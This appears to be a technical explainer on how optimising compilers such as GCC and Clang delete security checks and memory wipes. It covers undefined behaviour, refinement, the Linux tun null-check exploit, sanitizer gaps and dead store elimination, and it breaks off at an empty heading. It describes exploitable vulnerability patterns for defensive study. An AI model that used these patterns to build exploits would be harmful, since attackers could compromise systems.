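# Vulnerabilities introduced by optimising compilers, and whether learned optimisers could introduce them too

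## What an optimising compiler does and what it promises to preserve

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code that a processor can run. Most compilers in everyday use also optimise, which means they rewrite the program to run faster or take up less space. This rewriting should preserve the program's meaning. Sometimes, though, the compiler introduces a security hole that no one could find by reading the source code, called a compiler-introduced vulnerability. A bug in the compiler can cause one, but so can a compiler that works as designed and obeys every rule of the programming language.

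Much of the research on the problem concerns C and two open-source compilers, GCC and Clang. Clang is the C and C++ front end of a larger project called LLVM. Rust, Swift and Julia also compile through LLVM, so its behaviour affects a lot of software that contains no C.

### One function on its way to machine code

An optimising compiler usually has three parts, which Regehr's *How LLVM Optimizes a Function* describes in order. A front end turns the source into an intermediate representation (IR), the compiler's internal form of the program, which has a small set of instructions and doesn't depend on any particular processor. A middle end then runs a sequence of passes, each of which reads and rewrites the IR. Finally, a back end produces machine code for one kind of processor.

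We can follow the small C function below through all three. It comes from a 2015 workshop paper by D'Silva, Payer and Song, *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, and deliberately leaves the variable `x` unused.

```c
int inc(int a) {
    int x = a + 1;
    return a + 1;
}
```

Clang's front end makes no attempt to be clever about this. As Regehr, in *How Clang Compiles a Function*, explains, it gives every parameter and every local variable its own slot in stack memory, even where a glance would show that the slot is unnecessary. For `inc`, the body of the function in IR looks like this:

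```
%a.addr = alloca i32
%x      = alloca i32
store i32 %a, ptr %a.addr
%0      = load i32, ptr %a.addr
%add    = add nsw i32 %0, 1
store i32 %add, ptr %x
%1      = load i32, ptr %a.addr
%add1   = add nsw i32 %1, 1
ret i32 %add1
```

Each `alloca` reserves a slot, `store` writes to it and `load` reads it back. The type `i32` is a 32-bit integer. The `nsw` flag, short for "no signed wrap", carries over C's rule that signed overflow is undefined.

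One of the first passes to do anything here is mem2reg, which Popov (2023), in *A whirlwind tour of the LLVM optimizer*, demonstrates on a similar function. It replaces stack slots with named values that the program assigns exactly once. Three lines remain:

```
%add  = add nsw i32 %a, 1
%add1 = add nsw i32 %a, 1
ret i32 %add1
```

The write to `x` has already disappeared, since nothing ever read that slot. A clean-up pass then deletes the first addition, because nothing uses its result. On a 64-bit x86 processor the back end can turn what is left into two instructions:

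```
lea eax, [rdi + 1]
ret
```

The first instruction adds 1 to the argument and puts the sum where the caller expects it, and the second returns. Without optimisation, the machine code would have written both `a` and `x` to the stack and left them there on return. The leftover values don't matter for this function, but they might if `x` had held a password.

Real functions go through far more than this. In the list of passes that Popov prints for LLVM's highest optimisation level, the pass that tidies up small groups of instructions appears eight times, because passes create new work for one another. Popov gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to `n`, which takes two passes to remove. One pass works out a formula for the total, leaving a loop that does nothing, and a later pass deletes the empty loop. Passes also attach facts to the IR (this number is never negative,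 that function never writes to memory) that later passes rely on without rechecking. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, point out that optimisations enable and block each other in ways that are hard to predict, so choosing a good order for them is itself a research problem.

Programmers set the level of optimisation with a flag. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, the compiler skips most optimisation passes at `-O0`, the default, to keep compilation quick and debugging predictable. `-O1` turns on passes that make the program smaller and faster without adding much compile time. For Clang, Red Hat's *Customize the compilation process with Clang optimization options* (2019) describes `-O2` as optimising as far as possible without risking a much bigger binary, and `-O3` as accepting a bigger binary for more speed, though sometimes making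 the result worse. The exact passes at each level also depend on the target processor and the compiler's configuration, according to GCC's documentation. One source file can therefore compile to many different binaries, and a flaw can be present in the `-O2` binary but absent from the `-O0` binary.

### Undefined behaviour and refinement

All these rewrites must preserve the program's observable behaviour. Under C's "as-if" rule, the compiled program need not carry out the steps in the source, as long as it behaves as if it did. Svoboda calls this rule a core tenet of the standard in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft written for a study group of the C standards committee. Observable behaviour is roughly the program's input and output, how the program ends, and its accesses to variables that the programmer has marked `volatile`, which means the compiler must keep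 every read and write. Writing to `x` in `inc` is not observable, so the compiler may drop it.

The other gap in the rules is undefined behaviour, which the C standard defines as behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". It results from operations such as dividing by zero, writing past the end of an array, or letting a signed integer overflow (grow beyond the largest value its type can hold). The committee left these cases undefined on purpose. Checking every array access while the program runs would slow it down, Svoboda argues, and a language can't prescribe a response to an error that nothing detects. So C makes programmers responsible for avoiding these operations, and the compiler may assume when optimising that they never happen.

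Svoboda's example is the expression `(x * 4) / 4`. If `x` is an unsigned 32-bit integer holding 2,000,000,000, the multiplication wraps around to 3,705,032,704 and the division gives 926,258,176. C defines that wrapping, so the compiler has to reproduce it. If `x` is signed, the overflow is undefined, and the compiler may cancel the 4s and return `x`. The `nsw` flag in the IR above records the same freedom for `inc`, where any result is allowed if `a` is already the largest possible integer.

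Compiler researchers combine these rules in a test called refinement. Write *S* for the source program, *T* for the target program that the compiler makes from it, and *B*(*P*, *i*) for the set of observable behaviours that program *P* may show on input *i*. Then *T* refines *S* when

for every input *i* on which *S* is defined,  *B*(*T*, *i*) ⊆ *B*(*S*, *i*).

The formula means that wherever the original program has a defined meaning, the optimised program does only what the original was allowed to do. The relation is "subset" rather than "equals" because a language sometimes permits several outcomes and lets the compiler pick one. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool that applies this test to LLVM's passes, says that an optimisation may remove non-determinism but never add it. The formula does not restrict what the optimised program does on inputs for which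 the original is undefined.

LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour in its IR gives the example of a function that computes 3 / *v* if a condition holds and returns 0 otherwise. Even if the condition nearly always holds, it would be wrong to rewrite the function to do the division first, unconditionally, and choose the result afterwards. When the condition is false and *v* is zero, the original returns 0 but the rewritten version divides by zero. Refinement fails because the source is defined on that input and the target shows a new behaviour.

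If every pass refines its input, the whole sequence of passes does too. CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved most of it correct with a proof assistant, relies on this. Each of its 15 passes has its own proof, and together these proofs give one theorem about the compiler. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) gives a version of that theorem with a proviso, like the one in the formula, that the source program must never "go wrong".

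### Breaking the rules, or keeping them and losing something anyway

When refinement fails, the binary does something that the language rules forbid for that source. This kind of compiler bug is called a miscompilation. Lopes and Regehr list many reasons why such bugs persist. Some corner cases in language standards are obscure, and the meaning of the IR can be even more obscure because compiler developers have often not written it down precisely.

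LLVM's "poison" values, for example, mark the result of an operation that has gone wrong when the program hasn't yet used that result in a way that matters. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings for LLVM's instruction for choosing between two values when an input is poison. Different parts of the compiler used several of those meanings at once, which led to real miscompilations. Each pass can be correct under one reading of the rules, yet the passes can still produce wrong code when combined.

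Whether an optimisation counts as a miscompilation can depend on whether one judges the compiler by the C standard or by the rules of its own IR. The current C standard includes a note that output produced before a program reaches undefined behaviour must still appear, but LLVM's manual allows the optimiser to delete a `printf` call, which prints text, if undefined behaviour is certain to follow it.

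In the other kind of failure, the compiler has no bug. Every pass satisfies refinement and the binary does what the language requires, but a protection that the programmer wrote into the source is gone. D'Silva and colleagues named this the correctness-security gap. They asked how an optimisation could be formally proved correct and still introduce a vulnerability, and answered that the proof uses an abstract machine that leaves out parts of the real machine's state that an attacker can exploit.

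A correctness proof describes execution on an idealised computer, which D'Silva and colleagues call the source machine. It has variables, a call stack and a heap, but it differs from a real computer in ways an attacker can exploit. When a function returns on the source machine, its local variables cease to exist, whereas on a real computer their values stay in memory until something overwrites them. The source machine has no clock, so computations that differ only in speed look the same. It also has a special "undefined" value, while a real register holds whatever bits happen to be in it.

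The paper formalises this by treating correctness as a game. A security analyst picks a run of the compiled program up to a point where something is visible, and the compiler writer must answer with a run of the source program that shows the same thing. If the writer can always answer, the two programs are equivalent *for that choice of what is visible*. For `inc`, if only arguments and return values are visible, the writer can always answer, so removing `x` is provably correct. The same proof method gives a different result if the machine model also makes leftover stack memory visible. After `inc(5)`, the original leaves a 5 and a 6 behind, while the optimised version in the paper's model leaves only the 5. No run of the original matches that, so the writer has no answer.

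Losing this game does not by itself make a program insecure. The optimised `inc` leaves less data behind than the original. Harm comes when the compiler deletes a write that was there to protect something, and neither the game nor the compiler can distinguish such a write from a pointless one.

CompCert has a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves a program's behaviour, but its manual explicitly excludes execution time and memory consumption from that behaviour. This is good evidence that even a carefully built compiler may not guarantee how long a computation takes.

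D'Silva and colleagues sort the resulting weaknesses into three classes:

- **Persistent state:** sensitive data stays in memory after the programmer meant it to be gone.
- **Undefined behaviour:** the compiler removes security-relevant code, such as an overflow check, on the assumption that the undefined case never arises.
- **Side channels:** the compiled program leaks information through something like its running time, although the source was written to avoid that.

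The optimisations responsible are thoroughly ordinary ones, such as copying a function's body into its caller or computing a repeated expression only once.

Persistent state and side channels can affect source code that follows the rules of C, because refinement doesn't cover leftover memory or running time. The undefined-behaviour class is somewhat different, because a deleted overflow check usually involves source code that breaks those rules on some input, and refinement doesn't apply on that input. A programmer can in principle fix the check within standard C, but standard C has no general way to require constant running time.

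The paper bases its argument on short code listings and does not establish how often the problems it describes occur in practice. It rejects the obvious remedy, turning optimisation off, as too slow. CompCert's own benchmarks give a rough idea of the slowdown. Code compiled with CompCert runs about 10% slower than GCC's at `-O1` but about twice as fast as GCC's at `-O0`.

### Learned optimisers

People wrote the passes described so far and decided their order. In a learned optimiser, a trained model does some of that work. When Lopes and Regehr surveyed the field in 2018, machine learning in compilers mostly meant tuning existing choices, such as which passes to run in which order, or when to copy a function into its caller. A model of that kind selects among transformations that compiler engineers wrote. Regehr notes that in LLVM, where the IR keeps the same meaning from the first pass to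 the last, any sequence of passes should in principle be safe from miscompilation. Language models have since made it practical for the model itself to write the optimised program or a new rewrite rule for the compiler. Code from such a model has no refinement proof unless someone supplies one, and that proof would still not cover memory contents or timing.

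## Safety checks deleted because the compiler assumed they could not matter

### A null check in the Linux kernel

The best-known deleted safety check comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2009 the kernel's driver for virtual network devices, called tun, contained these lines, slightly simplified:

```c
struct tun_struct *tun = ...;
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
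    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, the memory address of a record describing a device. A null pointer, which on Linux is address zero, means there is no record. The third line checks for a null pointer so that the function can return an error. But the programmer mistakenly put this check after the second line, which dereferences the pointer, meaning it reads from the record at that address.

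*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) explains that this bug is fairly mild without optimisation. The kernel normally forbids access to the page of memory at address zero, so the second line fails and the kernel ends the process. If an attacker has managed to make that page accessible, the read succeeds, but the check on the third line then catches the null pointer and stops the attack.

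GCC removed the second of these defences. Dereferencing a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so GCC assumed after the second line that `tun` was not null. The test on the third line could then never succeed, so GCC deleted it along with the `return`. An attacker who could place data at address zero could then make the kernel treat it as a genuine device record. The function then wrote to an address that depended on the record, which let the attacker take control of the kernel.

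Linux has a setting for the lowest address that a program may use, which should have made it difficult to place data at address zero. However, Corbet (2009) explains in *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2* that security modules could override this limit. A machine running SELinux, an extension meant to restrict what programs can do, was therefore easier to attack than one without it. *Bypassing Linux' NULL pointer dereference exploit prevention (mmap_min_addr)* (2009) describes a separate flaw that also let programs get around the limit. Kernel developers patched this flaw in July 2009.

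Brad Spengler, a security developer, made the problem public with a working exploit. The Register (2009) reported on 17 July that the exploit worked on kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, and that only one vendor had shipped the affected code, in a test version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2009-1897.

Testing the pointer before reading from it fixes the source code. According to a Gentoo bug report (2009), kernel developers also queued a patch for the stable releases that turns on GCC's `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` flag, which makes the compiler keep such checks. *CVE-2009-1897 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the absence of this flag as a condition of the vulnerability. With the flag on, the misordered code would still read from address zero, but it would then reach the check and return an error.

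### A guard against ten inputs

Compilers delete integer overflow guards by similar reasoning. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, gives the example of a programmer who writes `if (x+10 < x)` to check whether adding 10 to `x` would overflow. If `x` is a signed 32-bit integer holding its largest value, 2,147,483,647, then on ordinary hardware adding 10 wraps around to −2,147,483,639. The sum is smaller than `x`, so the guard detects the overflow.

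The compiler's reasoning goes like this:

1. Signed overflow is undefined, so only values of `x` for which `x + 10` does not overflow need to be considered.
2. For all of those values, `x + 10` is the ordinary arithmetic sum, which is larger than `x`.
3. The comparison is therefore always false, and the compiler can delete it together with the code it guards.

The sum overflows only when `x` is between 2,147,483,638 and 2,147,483,647, which is 10 values out of 2³², or about 1 in 429 million. For every other value the guard is false, so deleting it changes nothing. Refinement holds because the deletion matters only on the ten inputs that the guard was written to catch. Random testing would be very unlikely to reveal the loss, since a million random values of `x` have roughly a 0.2% chance of including one of the ten, but an attacker who controls `x` can choose one deliberately.

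*Finding Bugs Compiler Knows but Doesn't Tell You* (Wu, Liu and colleagues) shows a compiler deleting the overflow check `size > size+1`. Given the largest possible integer, the unoptimised program reports an overflow. When compiled with Clang at `-O3`, the same program doesn't report it and prints a size of −2147483648.

Wang and colleagues tried six such checks on twelve C compilers, ten of them commercial, and every compiler deleted at least one. In their newest versions, eight of the twelve deleted the overflow guard `x + 100 < x`, and four deleted a null check that followed a dereference. A 2001 version of GCC already removed the overflow guard, and later versions of GCC and Clang removed more kinds of check as their analysis improved. Two commercial compilers for embedded systems removed the guard even at `-O0`, so turning optimisation off does not reliably preserve it.

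Sometimes a compiler weakens a check without deleting it. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, tested `data + size < data` to catch a size so large that the address would wrap around. Wang and colleagues found that GCC and Clang both rewrote this as `size < 0`. The new check still catches negative sizes, but it lets large positive ones through, so the program can read past the end of its buffer.

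### When several passes remove a check together

Checking array bounds with plain comparisons that can't overflow may not be enough to avoid these problems, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. One function takes an index into an array of 100 elements and returns the address of that element, or null if the index is out of range. A second function calls the first and reads from the returned address without testing for null. The programmer expects a bad index to crash the program, and without optimisation it does. But at `-O3`, an index of −1 makes the program print the value stored just before the array.

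The compiler first copies one function into the other, which puts the bounds check and the read in the same function. It then turns the branch into a single instruction that selects either null or the element's address. Because reading from null is undefined, a clean-up pass simplifies the read from "null or this address" to a read from the address. Nothing now uses the result of the bounds comparison, so the compiler deletes the comparison too. This is a multi-step failure, meaning that the transformations produce the insecure result only in combination.

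Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. A function was supposed to return null for one kind of drawing surface, but the code calling it never tested for null. The optimised browser skipped the distinction and treated the surface as a different kind of object.

A team also used a deleted null check to escape Chrome's sandbox at the 2020 Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. The sandbox is meant to keep a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. According to Xu and colleagues, the compiler had removed the check, and the team turned its absence into a use-after-free, an access to memory that the program has already released.

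### A checker for code that may vanish

These cases are hard to find by reading the source, so Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK that searches for what they call unstable code. Code is unstable if a compiler could legally change it under the real C rules but not under the rules of a hypothetical dialect. In that dialect, integers and pointers wrap around on overflow, and a null pointer simply points to address zero.

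STACK approximates the definition by optimising each program twice. The first time it makes no use of undefined behaviour, and the second time it does. If a piece of code disappears only the second time, STACK reports it. For a piece of code *e* and an input *x*, let *R*ₑ(*x*) mean that the program reaches *e*, and *U*ₑ(*x*) mean that *e* has undefined behaviour. The compiler's assumption that the program *P* never does anything undefined is then

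Δ(*x*) = ⋀ over all *e* in *P* of (*R*ₑ(*x*) → ¬*U*ₑ(*x*)).

In words, any code the program reaches is well defined. STACK passes these conditions to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. STACK reports *e* if some input satisfies *R*ₑ(*x*) but none satisfies *R*ₑ(*x*) ∧ Δ(*x*). In the tun driver, the program reaches the `return` only if `tun` is null, but Δ requires `tun` to be non-null. No value satisfies both, so STACK reports the check and identifies the earlier dereference as the cause.

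For expressions such as `x + 10 < x`, STACK proposes a simpler replacement, such as "false", and uses a solver to look for an input on which the two differ. They differ for ten values of `x` if arithmetic wraps on overflow, but for none once STACK assumes that overflow never happens, so it issues a warning.

Checking a whole program this way would take too long, so STACK checks one function at a time. It also ignores code that comes from macros and inlined functions, because those often contain harmless redundant checks. Both shortcuts can cause it to miss real problems. It found seven of ten known examples from earlier collections.

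Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues used STACK to find 160 new bugs, all of which the developers of the affected software confirmed and fixed. They included 32 in the Linux kernel, 21 in FFmpeg and its offshoot Libav, and 11 in Kerberos, a system for logging in over a network. An attacker could exploit one of the Kerberos bugs remotely. The most common cause was null dereference, which accounted for 44 bugs. The compiler did not introduce all 160, since some of the code misbehaves with or without optimisation.

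The tool also flagged at least one piece of unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contained C or C++, about 40%. Some of these warnings would be harmless. When the team reviewed all 68 reports for the Postgres database, they found 9 bugs that the developers fixed promptly, 29 checks that compilers from Intel or PathScale already discarded, and 4 pieces of redundant code. The remaining 26 were checks that none of the tested compilers removed but a future one might, which the paper calls time bombs. A program can therefore lose a check years after an audit, just because its developers upgraded the compiler.

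Most of the Debian warnings depended on a single instance of undefined behaviour, but 2,579 depended on more than one, and four depended on eight. A person reading the source would have little chance of spotting those.

### Protections that the programmer asked the compiler to add

Programmers can also have the compiler insert checks, using the sanitizers in GCC and Clang. These checks stop the program and print a report when they detect an error. AddressSanitizer checks for invalid memory accesses, MemorySanitizer for uses of uninitialised memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for problems such as signed overflow. Because the added checks are slow, developers mostly use sanitizers in testing, and usually with some optimisation on.

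In *Don't Look UB* (2023), Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues tested whether sanitizers still work after the compiler has optimised a program. Their tool generates random programs, compiles each one with and without optimisation, and runs both versions. If only the unoptimised version reports an error, an optimisation has removed a check that should have failed. They found 17 such optimisations in Clang, 14 of which affected only AddressSanitizer, and 5 in GCC.

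Optimisation can hide bugs from AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer mainly because Clang adds their checks after the main optimisation passes have run. Suppose that a program releases some memory, writes 4 to it, then reads it back and returns the value. One pass replaces the read with the number 4. The write now has no purpose, so another pass removes it. By the time AddressSanitizer runs, there is no memory access left to check. Optimisation hides far fewer bugs from UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer because Clang's front end inserts its checks before optimisation starts.

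In that example the optimised program is safe because the compiler removed the faulty accesses. But the developer gets a clean test result for faulty source code, and a different compiler version or optimisation level may leave the accesses in. Isemann and colleagues found 19 bugs in real software that had been hidden this way, most of them memory leaks and uninitialised reads.

Other cases do direct harm. The paper includes a small, artificial password program with three memory bugs, all modelled on bugs in real software. The sanitizers catch all three at `-O0`, but at `-O2` they report nothing, and the optimiser removes the password check, so the program accepts any password.

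A requested check can also be missing because the compiler never inserted it. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from LLVM's issue tracker, number 129951. The programmer compiles with `-fsanitize=bounds`, which asks for array accesses to be checked. Clang catches an out-of-bounds access written as `p->array[size]`. If the program first takes the address `&p->array[size]` and then reads from it, the memory access is the same, but Clang leaves out the check and the out-of-bounds read goes unreported.

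### Was the source already faulty?

One could object that the source code in these cases was already broken. People disagreed about this after the tun exploit. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, wrote that the compiler had introduced a vulnerability that did not exist in the source. A commenter on a bug report, Arch Linux's *[kernel26] CVE-2009-1987 null pointer dereference vulnerability in tun_chr_poll()* (2009), pointed out that the code dereferenced the pointer before testing it.

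As a statement about C, the objection holds for deleted checks in general. Unless the compiler has a bug, deleting a check can let an attack through only if the source has undefined behaviour on the attacker's input, and refinement does not apply to such input.

But programmers rely on undefined behaviour in different ways. Someone who writes `x + 10 < x` is relying on integers to wrap around, and the guard works until a compiler removes it. The programmer who wrote the tun code had made a mistake, and the check would have contained the damage. Xu and colleagues describe a GCC bug report about code that dereferenced a null pointer on purpose, because address zero is usable memory on some embedded devices. In all three cases, the optimisation made the outcome worse than the source alone would have. In the tun case, code that would have returned an error instead let an attacker take over the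 kernel.

The objection is weaker for sanitizers, since they exist to catch faulty source code. In LLVM issue 129951, the compiler is at fault for failing to report an out-of-bounds read, even though the read itself is the programmer's mistake. Similarly, Pradhan and colleagues count the missing bounds check as a compiler-introduced security bug, but exclude a program that prints an uninitialised variable, where the complaint against GCC was only that it gave no warning.

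The objection fails completely for leftover secrets and timing leaks, which can arise from source that has no undefined behaviour at all.

### Defences and what they cost

The most reliable defence is to write checks that never do anything undefined, because a compiler has to preserve their results. Instead of `x + 10 < x`, a programmer can write `x > INT_MAX - 10`, which tests the same condition without overflowing. For the FFmpeg check, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the size with the space left in the buffer, and testing separately for negative sizes. GCC and Clang also provide built-in functions such as `__builtin_add_overflow`, which adds two numbers and returns whether the addition overflowed. The 2023 edition of the C standard includes a similar operation, `ckd_add`.

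Compiler flags can switch off some of the assumptions for existing code. `-fwrapv` makes signed integers wrap around, which keeps the overflow guard, and `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` protects null checks. When Wang and colleagues surveyed such flags in 2013, GCC had none for oversized shifts or division, and other compilers did not always support the same flags or interpret them the same way. For sanitizers, Isemann and colleagues built a version of Clang that avoids the harmful optimisations. This added 4% to the overhead.

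Warnings would help too, and people have asked for them since the tun exploit. Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, a mailing-list reply to Spengler, asked why GCC had no option to warn about null checks it deleted as useless. Fourteen years later, Isemann and colleagues found that neither GCC nor Clang reliably warned about the sanitizer problems they had uncovered. Part of the difficulty is that the optimiser's analysis reveals more than the analysis used to issue warnings. For instance, Clang's optimiser can detect a bug by copying one function into another, which its warning system can't do.

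Compiler developers have traditionally defended these optimisations on grounds of speed. In 2025, Popescu and Lopes, in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, measured how much faster the optimisations make programs. They modified LLVM to let them switch off 18 uses of undefined behaviour, then ran 129 performance tests from 24 programs on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. They treated any change of less than 2% as noise.

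They found that exploiting undefined behaviour brought minimal performance gains. Keeping null checks slowed pbzip2, a file compressor, by 3.2%, and they judged that a modest improvement to LLVM could recover this loss. The largest slowdown they analysed was 13%, in a JSON-reading library. It came from dropping the compiler's assumptions about the objects that C++ functions work on, and it disappeared when they let the compiler optimise across source files.

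Some individual loops are affected more than the averages suggest. On some processors, assuming that signed integers never overflow can make a loop up to 40% faster, so a program that spends most of its time in such a loop might slow down noticeably with `-fwrapv`. The study also covers only one compiler and runs every test on a single thread. Still, it is good evidence that many programs could keep their null checks and overflow guards with little loss of speed. Popescu and Lopes caution that the flags do not repair the source, so a program that still triggers undefined behaviour may misbehave in some other way.

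## Secrets left in memory and values read twice

A compiler can also remove a protection from code with no undefined behaviour if the protection consists of writing to memory that the program never reads again.

Programs that handle passwords and encryption keys often overwrite them after use, so that a later bug can't expose them. C programs usually do this by calling `memset`, a library function that fills a block of memory with a single value, in this case zero. But the program has finished with the secret by then, so nothing reads the zeros. Compiler engineers call such a write a dead store, and GCC and Clang remove dead stores at `-O1` and above in a pass called dead store elimination. Refinement allows this because it doesn't cover leftover memory. The secret therefore stays in memory, which is the standard example of what D'Silva and colleagues call a persistent-state weakness.

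A secret left in memory does no harm until another bug reveals it. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. A malicious server could read a user's private keys by combining a memory disclosure bug with faulty memory wipes. OpenSSH patched the flaw in January 2016.

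### A hash in the Linux kernel

In August 2014 a user reported that GCC 4.8.3 was deleting wipes from the Linux kernel's random-number driver, which supplies random bytes for purposes such as making keys. One of the affected functions computes a hash, copies out the result and then wipes its own copy:

```c
static void extract_buf(struct entropy_store *r, __u8 *out) {
    ...
    memset(&hash, 0, sizeof(hash));
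}
```

GCC treats `memset` as a function that only writes to the memory passed to it. Since `hash` is a local variable and no later statement reads it, GCC can delete the call, which leaves the hash on the stack.

In a patch to *random*, Borkmann replaced the `memset` calls in three functions with a new helper, `memzero_explicit`. Ts'o (2014), the driver's maintainer, accepted the patch in the *random* thread a day later. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'random_for_linus'*, the message that accompanied the patch into the main kernel, described the helper as "guaranteed not to be optimized away by GCC". Borkmann then used Coccinelle, a tool that finds and rewrites C code, to search the kernel's cryptographic code for the same pattern, and replaced those calls too.

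### Why the replacement needed two repairs

The helper calls `memset` and follows it with an empty assembly block. The block adds no instructions to the binary, but it includes a declaration of what the assembly might access, which the compiler must account for. The original helper and its two repairs differ only in that declaration.

The original declared that the assembly might change the pointer to the buffer. This stops GCC from assuming where the pointer leads, but not from treating the buffer as unread and removing the wipe. The wipe survived anyway because the helper was in a separate source file. GCC compiled the driver without access to the helper's code, so it had to keep the call.

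A contributor using the name mancha security (2015) made the first repair, in a patch to *lib*, the kernel's library code. The kernel still contained the calls, but link-time optimisation, which lets a compiler optimise across source files, could copy the helper into its callers and expose the `memset` as a dead store. In a small test simulating this with a 20-byte buffer, GCC wrote no zeros. The patch switched to `barrier()`, which tells the compiler that the macro's assembly code may read or write any memory, and GCC then zeroed all 20 bytes.

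Barros had written the original declaration for a different function, one that compares secret values, and explained this in a reply to mancha's *kernel RNG and its secrets* (2015). That function has to hide values held in registers from the optimiser, which `barrier()` does not do. So neither declaration could safely replace the other everywhere.

The second repair was for Clang. If a function never passes on the address of a local buffer, LLVM can conclude that the assembly cannot access the buffer, even if it may touch "any" memory. LLVM can then remove the wipe as a dead store again. Its developers did not regard this as a bug. In a further patch to *lib* in April 2015, Borkmann (2015) changed the declaration so that the assembly receives the pointer itself, which forces both compilers to assume that it reads the buffer.

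The commit message in the Linux kernel's *lib* history describes the Clang problem as "more of a theoretical issue" for the kernel at that time, but Sankar later found the same underlying pattern in the kernel's code for SHA-256, a common hash function. A function in that code wiped a record belonging to its caller, and the compiler had to keep the wipe as long as the caller might read the record afterwards. Once the compiler had inlined the function, copying it into its caller, it could determine that nothing read the record after the wipe, so it deleted the wipe. This is a multi-step failure, since neither inlining nor dead store elimination alone would have removed the wipe. Ts'o's *Making sure memory erasure is not optimized away* still recommended `memzero_explicit` in 2022, with the declaration from the second repair.

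### How well other projects wipe their secrets

Many other projects have written their own wiping functions. Yang and colleagues collected the techniques from open-source security software and rated them. An "effective" technique should always work if the programmer implements it properly. One that is "effective in practice" worked with every setting they tried on GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler, but isn't guaranteed to work. A "flawed" technique fails in at least one configuration.

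| Technique | Rating by Yang and colleagues | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Windows' `SecureZeroMemory` | Effective | Windows only |
| BSD's `explicit_bzero` | Effective | Relies on the C library being separate from the program |
| `memset_s`, an optional part of C | Effective | Major C libraries did not provide it |
| Hand-written assembly | Effective | Needs a version for each type of processor |
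| Calling `memset` through a `volatile` function pointer | Effective in practice | The compiler must read the pointer but need not make the call |
| Writing through a `volatile` data pointer | Effective in practice | C leaves open whether such a write counts as `volatile` |
| Empty assembly that receives the buffer's address | Effective in practice | GCC and Clang only |
| Turning off the compiler's built-in `memset` | Flawed | Some library headers call the built-in version anyway |
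| Helper with a replaceable ("weak") definition | Flawed | Link-time optimisation can see through it |

Sources disagree about whether wiping memory through a `volatile` data pointer works. Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data*, part of the GNU C Library manual, says that this method "doesn't work at all" because some compilers ignore the qualifier and remove the write. Yang and colleagues saw it work on three major compilers, which is decent evidence for the versions they tested, but they agree that the C standard doesn't guarantee it. The `volatile` function pointer has also spread to a wiping function by Linaro (2019), which cites Yang and colleagues' paper in a comment.

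Yang and colleagues then tested eleven well-known security projects. They modified Clang 3.9 to report every write it removed because nothing used the memory afterwards, compiled each project with its usual optimisation settings, and read the reports to pick out the wipes. Clang removed 51 wipes, 32 of them on data the team judged sensitive.

Only three projects, OpenSSH, OpenSSL and the Bitcoin client, had a reliable wiping function and used it consistently. Four had a flawed one: OpenVPN, Kerberos, Libsodium and Mozilla's cryptographic library NSS. The wipes that the compiler removed from OpenVPN included one for a session key. Libsodium lost none, because its flaw appears only with link-time optimisation, which it doesn't use. The remaining four (Tor, Tarsnap, Libgcrypt and Crypto++) had a sound function, but their developers sometimes called plain `memset` instead. Tarsnap, an encrypted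 backup service, had ten such calls in the file that handles its keys.

Ordinary tests would not reveal any of this, since a program with a missing wipe produces the same results as one with the wipe intact, so someone has to inspect the machine code of each build.

### Changing the compiler instead

Because developers forget to call the right function, Yang and colleagues also built a version of Clang that keeps writes that are probably meant to erase secrets. It preserves a dead store that writes a constant value to a constant number of bytes if the compiler would have removed it because the variable goes out of scope before being read again. It still removes a write when a later one covers the same memory, since the later write erases the secret anyway.

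Speed appears to be a weak reason for deleting wipes. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of performance tests, programs built with the modified compiler ran within 1% of their speed under ordinary `-O2`, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. Even with dead store elimination switched off entirely, speed changed by no more than 1% on every program but one, where the difference was within 2%.

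However, the rule would miss one of the lost wipes in Kerberos, because it covers only wipes of a constant number of bytes and this one clears a key whose length is known only at run time. The modified compiler also keeps some harmless dead stores, because it can't tell which data is secret. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether removing dead stores has introduced a leak. Yang and colleagues suggest that programmers could instead mark variables as secret and leave the compiler to wipe them, but this would require changes to existing code.

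Keeping the wipe doesn't remove every copy of the secret either. The GNU C Library has two functions, `explicit_bzero` and `memset_explicit`, whose writes the compiler must preserve. Its manual warns that copies may remain in registers and in temporary stack space, which a library function can't reach. Calling the function can even briefly expose a key that had only been in a register, because the compiler may have to copy the key to memory for the function to erase, while the original stays in the register. The manual still recommends these functions in most situations, and says that the only more thorough method at present is to write the whole sensitive operation in assembly.

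Some passes also keep secrets in memory longer without deleting any code. D'Silva and colleagues give the example of a function that reads a password and returns its hash. If the compiler copies this function into its caller, the password is stored in the caller's stack frame and can stay there until the caller returns. In another example, the compiler loads a secret before checking whether the program has the privileges to use it, because the check usually succeeds.

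### Lost wipes in real binaries

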